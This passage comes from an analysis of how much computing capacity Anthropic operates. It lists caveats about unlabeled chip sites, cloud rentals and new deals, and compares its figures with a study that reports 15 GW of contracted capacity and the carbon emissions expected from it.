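- **Unlabeled sites.** The chip table names no user in 87 of its 248 rows, and some of those chips may be Anthropic's. Anyone repeating the calculation should also search the full download for other sites labeled with Anthropic.
- **Ordinary cloud rentals.** Anthropic can rent chips from Google, Microsoft and others without either company naming the building.
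- **Small sites.** According to Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, both companies are looking for facilities of 20 to 30 MW, well below Epoch AI's usual threshold.
- **New agreements.** Anthropic signed a $45 billion computing deal with the cloud company Nscale in August, according to DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal*. A price doesn't show where the chips will be or when they will start running.

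Some announced capacity should be left out because it isn't operating yet. Epoch AI describes loans financing five Fluidstack data centers for Anthropic, with 1.43 GW of critical IT capacity. River Bend in Louisiana, a Fluidstack site on Lockwood's list, isn't due to open its first data hall until the second quarter of 2027.

### Comparison with a study of future power

Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) reports a much larger number for Anthropic, 15 GW of contracted computing capacity as of October. It also estimates what will power that capacity in 2028 and how much carbon dioxide this will emit, with a central estimate of 32 million metric tons a year and a range of 17 to 38 million.

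Contracts for unfinished buildings are the right starting point for that purpose, but not for estimating how many chips Anthropic can use today. The study also measures power rather than computing capacity. Dividing its 15 GW by the 2.1 GW in the high figure above would mostly compare future contracts with current operations.

The study's figure for specific sites is closer, at 5.9 to 9.6 GW of the 15 GW. The plans for the six sites come to about 5.9 GW of IT power by late 2028, or 7.6 GW of facility power at Epoch AI's default ratios, if all of Colossus 2 is counted at the 1,776 MW of IT power Epoch AI now projects. Using Epoch AI's earlier projection of 1,531 MW for Colossus 2, the totals would be 5.7 and 7.3 GW, and without Colossus 2 they are 4.2 and 5.1 GW. The ranges overlap, but the two lists may contain different sites, so a proper comparison would match the study's published dataset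 to Epoch AI's table by location. The study doesn't assign the other 5.4 to 9.1 GW of contracted capacity to specific sites, so matching sites can't account for it.
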